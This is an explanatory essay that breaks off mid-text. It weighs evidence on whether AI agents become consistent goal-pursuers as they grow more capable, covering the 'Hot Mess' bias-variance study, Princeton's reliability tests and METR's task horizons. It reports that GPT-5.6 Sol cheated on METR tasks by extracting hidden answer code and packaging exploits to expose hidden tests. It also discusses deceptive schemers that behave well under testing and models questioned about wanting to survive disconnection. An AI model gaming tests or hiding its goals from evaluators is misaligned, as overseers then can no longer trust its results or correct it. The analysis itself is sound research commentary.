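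A commenter on RobertM's post argues that great competence is hard to combine with random goals. Suppose an agent picks a goal at random and pursues it skilfully. If it loses much of its information about what it was doing yesterday, it may pick a different goal today, and it will flail about despite its abilities. For a language-model agent, though, a note in the context window can preserve the goal until the run ends. The argument therefore supports a stable goal within each run, but leaves open whether different runs share the same goal.

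An agent with a single goal can still behave differently from one occasion to the next. A good poker player always wants to win, but she bluffs at random because predictable players lose.

The commenter who proposed the terms "absolute" and "relative" coherence accepts much of the case for alarm, and is at least 98 per cent confident that creating human-level AI soon would be the greatest tragedy in history so far. But they find it contrived to describe even humans as getting better and better at pursuing one goal. People get better at their projects and also take up new ones that need not fit the old ones.

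The gap between reliability and unity would narrow if companies gave one agent a single, very large job. When developers score a refund and a database repair separately, neither score rewards the agent for making the two serve a common end. If developers instead had an agent run the whole store for a year and trained it on the year's profit, refunds, repairs and purchases would all count toward one result, and selection for competence would favour decisions that fit together.

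## Whether errors become more random as models grow

Both cases rest mostly on argument, but one part of the dispute can be measured. For *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues gave language models the same questions and tasks at least 30 times each and measured how much of the error was the same mistake repeated and how much varied between attempts. Errors varied more on tasks where the models reasoned or acted for longer. Model size had no consistent effect.

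### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose the refund agent should tell Mei Davis that her return would save her $54.04. One agent quotes $50.04 in every run. Another quotes $50.04 in half its runs and $58.04 in the other half. Both are always wrong by $4, so both have an average squared error of 16. The agent that always quotes $50.04 has only *bias*, the gap between its average answer and the right one. The agent that alternates is right on average, and its error is all *variance*, the spread of its answers around their own average. In general,

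error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 for the agent that repeats its mistake and 1 for the one that alternates. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance on each question and divide the sum by the total error.

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times from scratch. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and sampled from it repeatedly. On multiple-choice questions they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets of examples with three samples for each. Their measure therefore reflects how consistent a model is across runs and, to some extent, how robust it is to changes in the prompt.

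Multiple-choice answers have no distances in dollars, so the main measure for them compares probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from probabilities p to probabilities q is the sum of p_c × ln(p_c/q_c) over the options c. If the right answer has probability 1, a model's error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. In an invented example, a model answers a two-option question twice, giving the right option a probability of 80 per cent the first time and 20 per cent the second. The KL measure uses a geometric average, which is 50 per cent for each option here. The average error is 0.916, of which 0.693 is the distance from the right answer to the model's average (the bias term) and 0.223 is the average distance from the model's average to the two attempts (the variance). Error-incoherence is therefore 0.223/0.916, or 24 per cent. The Brier score, a measure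 based on squared differences, gives 26 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with both measures.

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For SWE-bench Verified, agents tried to fix 500 real software problems, and small programs called unit tests checked the results. The models also answered questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small networks of their own to imitate an optimizer.

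### How a better agent can get a worse score

On the coding tasks, each unit test counts as 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is always 1. Suppose an agent passes a test with probability p. Its average result is p, so:

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that improves from 30 to 80 per cent on every task therefore becomes "more incoherent" while failing far less often:

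| | Passes 30% of the time | Passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Variance has fallen too, and error-incoherence rises only because bias has fallen faster. This follows from arithmetic rather than from an experiment, and it holds for the unit-test score but not for the KL measure used for multiple choice.

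Real agents fail some tests more often than others. Error-incoherence is the chance that an agent would pass a test on a fresh attempt, given a randomly chosen failure on that test. An agent that always passes eight tests in ten and never passes the other two has a score of 0. One that passes every test 80 per cent of the time has a score of 0.8. Both agents fail equally often, but rerunning a failed test can turn a failure into a pass only for the second.

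A very weak agent can be perfectly consistent, like the program that refuses every refund. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark that asks coding agents to improve software without changing what it does, a simple scaffold running GPT-4.1 got an improvement score of 0.0 in all five runs.

A rise in error-incoherence is therefore not necessarily bad news. To interpret it, we also need to know what happened to the total error.

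### Longer attempts fail in more varied ways

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and coding tasks by how many actions the agent took. In both cases, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer attempts. Among the Qwen3 models, it rose with reasoning length in nearly the same way at every size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

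Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called the result trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes, and there is no reason to expect consistent misbehaviour to grow with them. But on the coding tasks, which were scored pass/fail, error-incoherence would have fallen if longer tasks had simply lowered every pass rate. It rose, so more of the failures on longer tasks must have been on tests that the agent sometimes passed.

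To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's 30 attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less, and did the same by number of actions on the coding tasks. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model was answering. Another possibility is that a model that is unsure of an answer both reasons for longer and gives different answers between attempts, in which case neither causes the other.

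The best evidence on whether longer reasoning makes errors more random comes from an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer before it answers. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors more random, error-incoherence should have risen. Long attempts are therefore probably a sign that a model is struggling rather than the reason its answers vary.

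Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models go back and correct themselves. They looked for evidence by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. They found no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher density of "Wait" was associated with more error-incoherence.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) later reported the opposite effect, that reasoning makes models' errors more consistent. The two results could both be right if reasoning often makes a model settle on one wrong answer, while the questions that take the most reasoning still produce the most scattered errors.

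The finding about length has held up best. RobertM, who wrote the critique, thinks the paper could honestly have reported it, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. But it doesn't show which view is right, because under both views today's agents should fail erratically on long tasks. The views differ on whether better models will still fail erratically on tasks of the same length. The Qwen3 results suggest that size alone changes little at a given length of reasoning, which supports the weaker form of the lasting-incoherence view, but they don't show what better training would do. The study also didn't test work that lasts for days, because the coding agents had at most 250 messages and one hour per task.

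### Mixed results on size

To isolate the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence rises on hard questions because bias shrinks faster than variance. If bias² falls in proportion to N^(−a) and variance in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the number of weights, then the ratio of variance to bias² changes in proportion to N^(a−b), which grows with N whenever a is larger than b. For example, a model ten times larger might have a third of the bias² and half the variance. If bias² started at 0.30 and variance at 0.20, the error would drop from 0.50 to 0.20 while error-incoherence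 rose from 40 to 50 per cent. After two more tenfold increases, the model would be by far the most reliable, with an error below 0.04, but also the most "incoherent", with variance making up 69 per cent of that error.

Wrong answer keys could explain the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that every answer key is correct. Where a key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer every time is scored as making a consistent error. As models stop making real mistakes on easy questions, faulty keys would account for more of the remaining error, and error-incoherence would fall. The study doesn't test this.

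Other model families gave similarly mixed results. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion weights, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 models did not show this rise on the hardest questions. When Hägele and colleagues used both size and reasoning length to predict error-incoherence, length mattered much more.

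In a critique published on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, RobertM accused the paper of summarizing these results selectively. According to its abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but he argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. His original claim was stronger, and he softened it after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed to comparisons that didn't fit. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence and only one was mixed.

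RobertM's argument is the stronger one for language models, because of the three settings, only the mixed one measured how their errors change with size. Sohl-Dickstein's two settings are the informal survey from his 2023 essay, which recorded people's opinions, and the experiment with small networks.

In the small-network experiment, the task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the descent harder. A hand-coded optimizer descended from 20,000 random starting points, and networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights learned to predict its next step from its current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. The larger networks finished with less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and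 colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal, so their bias is no evidence about misaligned goals. Johnston answers that the experiment is still evidence that models learn the right target first, though how strong that evidence is remains open. Sohl-Dickstein adds that trends in small systems have often continued in large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments.

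That record is a good reason to measure trends, but here the measurement differs between the small networks and the large language models. The networks ran at temperature zero, so their variance came from 4,096 different starting points, while the language models' variance came from repeated attempts at the same question. The language models also didn't show the networks' clean trend. The experiment shows that bias can fall faster than variance as a model grows, but it gives little reason to expect this of a language model a million times larger.

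Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers cut the variance to 1/E and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. If bias² and variance both start at 0.1, error-incoherence drops from 50 per cent to 20 per cent with four answers and to 3 per cent with 32. But this works only where someone can collect many answers before anything happens, and a store can book Davis's return only once.

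### The models of 2026

No published study appears to have repeated this split of error into bias and variance on the models of 2026, but it could be calculated from existing repeated runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The pass/fail formula would apply directly to a record of every unit test, though five runs would understate the variance by a fifth on average, and 30 runs by a thirtieth. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) lists repeated runs of recent models as future work, to separate run-to-run variation from task difficulty and model ability.

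Some results on newer models show plenty of consistent error. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions in three wordings. In about 5 per cent of 23,170 observations, the model was highly consistent and wrong. In 78 per cent of those cases, it gave the same wrong answer to all three wordings. Because the study selected these cases for consistency, the 78 per cent is not the share of all errors that were consistent.

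*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) allows a rough estimate of that share from a small test of legal document understanding. Models labeled 30 items under twelve conditions each. The language model Astra gave the same label under all twelve conditions on 28 items, and on six of those the label was wrong. Those six items account for 72 wrong answers, and the two items on which its label varied account for at most 24. At least three quarters of Astra's errors on this test were therefore bias, the same wrong label repeated under every condition. Thirty items are too few to generalize from.

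The stability of coding agents can differ a lot even between recent models. *EvoWeb* (2026) gave agents a series of ten requests to change a web application, and ran the whole evaluation three times. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the overall grade was 0.004 for Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But the grade combines results from 32 applications, so it could stay steady even if an agent failed on different applications each time. An agent with steady results on every application might also be making the same mistakes in each run.

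None of this contradicts the finding about length. The tests with the most repeated mistakes used single questions or labels, and Hägele and colleagues also found that errors were less incoherent where models reasoned less. The two views differ about how the newest models behave on long tasks, which has not yet been measured.

### Consistent errors and stable goals

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as its absence. Neither reading is safe.

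A model can repeat an error because it has learned something false. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from different companies on 46 GPQA questions and found that they shared some confident errors. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. The study was exploratory, and suggests similar training data, shared misconceptions or faulty questions as possible causes. None of these involves a goal. If a refund agent has learned a price for Davis's bottle that is $4 too low, it will get her refund wrong every time without having the goal of cheating her.

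The other reading fails when a model has a reason to hide its goal. Writers on AI risk use "deceptive schemer" for a model that behaves well under testing so that it can pursue something else later. RobertM says the paper assumes such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, and that counts as bias. This is correct once the schemer acts, but RobertM points out that it would look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers are testing it. It would answer the GPQA questions as well as it could and make the errors expected of a model with its abilities, so no mixture of bias and variance on such questions could rule it out.

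RobertM also asks whether anyone should be reassured by the huge "incoherence" of a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein thinks they should be, to some extent, because if the model pursued a goal that nobody had trained into it, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and over time. This would make the model less dangerous, since its copies would be less likely to work toward the same unwanted end. But the argument assumes that the pursuit of unwanted goals varies along with errors on test questions, and the study has no evidence of that.

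The safety questions come closest to asking about goals, since some ask whether a model would want to survive. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, which suggests that it had no settled answer. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The study did not test what the model would do if someone were about to disconnect it. When the models answered in their own words, there was no single target, so the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread. The spread generally grew with the length of reasoning, but without a target it can't be divided into bias and variance.

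The paper's terms changed after one of its authors conceded that it measured only consistency across samples. The ICLR abstract says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The later version says that "their failures" become more incoherent, and uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post and called parts of it sloppy. He revised it to clarify that the measure is separate from the total amount of error and from how self-consistent successful runs are.

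The later abstract still predicts that future AIs are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". The experiments don't establish this. They show that models that fail at long assigned tasks often fail differently on the next attempt, and a model could do that whether or not it had a goal of its own.

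## Whether consistency improves along with accuracy

Agents completed far more tasks in 2026 than in 2024, but they became only slightly better at getting the same result twice. Rabanser and colleagues found this by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They measured consistency separately from accuracy, the average share of runs that succeed. Their measure of consistency includes both successes and failures, whereas error-incoherence describes only the errors.

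### Two agents that solve 60 per cent of tasks

Suppose a store tests two refund agents, and each succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs. The first always solves the same 60 per cent of cases and always fails the rest. The second has a 60 per cent chance on every case, so a customer owed a refund might get it in three runs out of five and be refused in the other two. Once the store knows which cases the first agent fails, it can send them to staff. It can't do this with the second agent, because it could fail on any case.

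The two agents differ in *outcome consistency*, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent has a p of 1 or 0 on every task, so it scores 1. The second has a p of 0.6 on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The agents also differ in *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed.

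| | Solves the same 60% of tasks every time | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer with good tests can generate many attempts and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024, because a customer-service agent has to get every case right. For each task, they estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With seven successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 21/45, or 47 per cent, while pass@2 is 93 per cent.

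Pass^8 also shows how GPT-4o's successes were spread across the retail cases. Its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent if it had had a 61 per cent chance of solving each case, and 61 per cent if it had solved the same cases every time. The actual figure was just under 25 per cent, which suggests that it solved some cases almost every time and others inconsistently.

The first version of the Princeton study miscalculated the consistency score, and the June 2026 version corrects the error. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, explains that the old formula scored a task 0 unless all its runs ended the same way. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the first version, reported scores from 30 to 75 per cent, which people should no longer cite.

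The corrected score overstates an agent's consistency when each task is run only a few times, though this is a smaller problem. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes four or all five will have the same result by chance, so its expected score is 0.2.

### How the Princeton tests worked

The first benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The study used 165 of them, the hardest of which take six or more steps. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

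The researchers report that they ran each agent five times on every task in its original wording. They also used GPT-4o to write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In further runs, they made tools fail or changed the format of the data, for example by writing a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They then used GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules.

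They set the temperature to zero where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They warn that agents may be less consistent at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those models ran at their providers' defaults. If those defaults involve random sampling, the test put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Reasoning models were still more reliable overall, although their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

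### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues report clear gains in calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. They suggest that developers may have trained for this, though companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it.

Some of the gain could be a by-product of higher accuracy, however. An agent that always claims 90 per cent confidence is 30 points too confident if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but only 10 points too confident if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3 per cent and a calibration score of 0.73, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 per cent and 0.89. If both models were overconfident throughout, these figures imply an average stated confidence of about 88 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent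 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would then be better calibrated mainly because it succeeds more often while stating about the same confidence. This can't explain every case, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Agents improved less at telling their successes from their failures. The score for this is how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the airline tasks but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored only 0.57. An agent that scores this low may be able to estimate roughly how many of its refunds are wrong, but it can't reliably identify which ones to pass to a person.

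The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

Most agents coped well with failing tools, but the test was easy, and even the least accurate agent on GAIA got a perfect score. According to the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, their software introduced a fault into 20 per cent of tool calls, then tried up to three times to recover, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success. All three attempts fail about one time in ten, so the agent had to deal with a failure in only about 2 per cent of calls.

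The models differed much more in how they handled reworded prompts. In Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, prompt robustness ranges from 0.66 to 1.00, where 1 means that rewording caused no loss of accuracy. The newest models generally made modest gains, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, up from 0.73 for GPT-5.2. Rewording lowered accuracy less on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

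The rewordings were imperfect. One original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording was about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to work out which city was meant. These tests also measure success at assigned tasks, so a model could pass them all even if its stated preferences changed with the wording.

Outcome consistency improved little, and the smaller models were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more from run to run. Their agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which the researchers take as a sign of unstable planning. This is weak evidence of unstable planning, because any change in the mix of actions also changes the sequence, so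 we should expect order to vary more than the mix even for an agent that plans well. The order often doesn't matter, for example when an agent has to look up both a customer and a flight.

### Why the consistency score barely moves

A simpler explanation for the consistency of small models is that they fail often. On GAIA, the least accurate agent succeeds 12.9 per cent of the time and the most accurate 79.2 per cent, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The first mostly repeats its failures and the second mostly repeats its successes, and the formula counts both as consistent.

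The formula implies that an agent's consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)², where A is its accuracy. This minimum is 0.55 at an accuracy of 12.9 per cent, 0 at 50 per cent, and 0.34 at 79.2 per cent. A model that improves from very poor to very good therefore passes through a middle range where it can be most inconsistent. Many of the 15 models were in or near that range, so the agents' behaviour could have changed a lot over those two years even if their consistency score stayed flat.

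GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show this well. On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled from 33.2 to 62.8 per cent, while outcome consistency went from 0.58 to 0.60. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and two runs of a task differ with probability 2p(1 − p), the share of paired runs that disagree is half of (1 − score). Multiplying by 5/4 corrects for the small number of runs. Out of 100 pairs of runs on the same task, we should expect roughly the following:

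| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs succeed | 20 | 50 |
| Both runs fail | 54 | 25 |
| One succeeds and one fails | 26 | 25 |

If GPT-5.2 succeeded at a task once, it had about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding again. For GPT-5.5 the chance was 80 per cent. This is a large improvement in consistency for someone who needs an agent to repeat what it has already done, even though the score hardly changed. But after a failure, a fresh attempt by GPT-5.2 would succeed about 20 per cent of the time, and one by GPT-5.5 about a third of the time. The newer model's remaining failures are more random, as Hägele and colleagues would predict, but mostly because it has stopped failing at tasks that the older one failed every time.

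On the airline tasks, the consistency score rose from 0.795 to 0.829, which is less than it may seem. These scores and the accuracy figures beside them don't fit the five runs per task that the paper describes, but they fit three runs exactly. On that reading, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The whole gain in consistency is one task. (If GAIA had only three runs as well, about 30 pairs in each column of the table would be mixed, and the pattern would be the same.)

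The scaffold can also distort the score. An audit by Princeton HAL found that the GAIA agent failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing, and these failures counted as perfect consistency. Agents could also reach the correct answers in a file on the computer or on public websites, which would have made some successes look more reliable than they were. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version.

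### Models released since mid-2026

None of this covers the models that companies now sell as their best. Princeton HAL still lists the same 15 agents, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. It reports that accuracy jumped in the last models it added while reliability improved much more slowly, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For GPT-5.5, that depends on which predecessor is used. The study tested GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5's overall reliability score on GAIA was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2 without it. Nearly all of that gain came from better handling of faulty tools and reworded questions.

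There is little evidence from elsewhere. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 had a lower pass rate than GPT-5.5 on identical private tasks and was less reliable over repeated runs. Toloka tested the two models at different times, so it can't rule out that something changed in OpenAI's systems in between. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that a newer model isn't always more consistent.

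Airline agents also still fall well short of perfect, with a best accuracy of 80.0 per cent on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which uses a successor to τ-bench. GPT-5.1 has that score, although the table includes the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Newer models may have stopped improving at such work, or some of the remaining tasks may be faulty, given how many of the original airline tasks had errors. The leaderboard reports accuracy from a representative run, so we can't tell from it whether the models fail on the same tasks each time.

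### What perfect accuracy would imply

People who expect the gap to close can reply that consistency will improve along with accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept the premise but call the argument "practically vacuous", because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

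They dismiss the argument too quickly. Accuracy constrains consistency well before it reaches 100 per cent, because the minimum consistency score, (2A − 1)², rises once accuracy, A, passes 50 per cent. On any fixed set of tasks, agents that keep getting better must eventually become consistent. The point about harder benchmarks does hold for agents at work, because people who find that an agent can handle refunds will try it on fraud investigations. There may always be some tasks on which the best agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The Princeton results can't show whether successes on those tasks will be as scattered as they are now, because the study compares models on the same tasks rather than on tasks at the edge of each model's ability.

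Over two years, agents' accuracy improved rapidly while their outcome consistency changed little, which supports the view that capability alone won't make agents coherent. But Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency may have improved slowly either because it is hard to train or because developers haven't tried. Only the first explanation would suggest that the problem will last. The second is plausible because the usual measure of success gives developers no reason to prefer consistency. The store's two refund agents are equally accurate, so they would rank equally on most leaderboards and receive the same average reward in training. For some products, such as a brainstorming tool, developers may even want different results each time.

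The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and Rabanser and colleagues say that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They had not yet tested the agents that programmers use, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Those products run the model inside software that their developers have tuned for the job, so the model's consistency score in a research scaffold may be a poor guide to how consistently the products behave.

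## What longer task horizons show about coherence

Agents' consistency on the Princeton tests barely changed in two years, but the tasks they can finish became far longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the figure is about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. If long tasks require coherence, as those who expect the gap to close argue, this trend is their best evidence. But longer tasks are usually harder too, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with coherence.

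### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR publishes current values in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.

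METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task of length t, the curve gives a success rate of

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The curve then puts its success rate at 20 per cent for tasks of just under four hours.

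The estimates depend on which tasks are in the pool. METR enlarged the pool in January 2026 and acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026). GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes with the old pool to 3 hours 34 minutes with the new one. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

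The uncertainty is much larger for the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task pool has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

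Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to estimate. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such runs. For example, if two of six runs at a task succeed honestly, two cheat and two fail, the success rate is 33 per cent when cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent when METR leaves the cheating runs out, and 67 per cent when cheating counts as success. Because METR has so few long tasks to fit the curve to, such differences can change the estimate a great deal.

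Some of the cheating took planning. GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Such a run doesn't do the assigned work, but its actions may serve one aim throughout. A measure of useful ability should count it as a failure, though that score can understate how well the agent holds to a plan.

METR published new measurements in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about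 a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are better treated as a sign that the trend has continued than as a measurement.

### What a long task demands

METR chooses tasks that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that kept rewriting its first task, as BabyAGI did, would fail at such a job however much it knew about programming.

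When METR announced its task-horizon measure in 2025, it wrote that agents often seemed to struggle with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than they lacked the skills for single steps. If that was the main obstacle, much of the growth in horizons since then should reflect better long-run coherence.

But people can also take a long time over a task because they lack knowledge that an agent has. Suppose a programmer needs six hours to repair a database, and spends five of them learning an unfamiliar query language. An agent that already knows the language might write the repair in one go. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one attempt and looking up fewer things. A twelve-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can keep to a plan for twelve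 hours. An agent's horizon can grow because it knows more, without it getting better at following a plan, and we can't tell from the horizon alone how much each contributed.

Some of the gain in task horizons could also come from the scaffold, the software around the model, rather than from the model itself. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, sometimes a developer's own product such as Claude Code or Codex, and adjusts it to remove spurious failures.

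The tasks also suit today's agents unusually well. They are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, as reinforcement learning requires. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

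These are failures of judgement, and an agent can follow a bad plan steadily. They are more a reason not to assume that METR's time horizons hold for other kinds of work than evidence of incoherence. Long horizons also don't measure unity of purpose, because METR assigns each task separately.

Even with these caveats, longer task horizons are some evidence of coherence. In many of the longer tasks, an agent has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next. Agents that now finish such tasks must be keeping track of their work better than agents did in 2023. It is harder to say how much better, but the shape of METR's curve might help, because an agent's success rate should fall more slowly as tasks get longer if it can recover from its mistakes.

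### A half-life for agents

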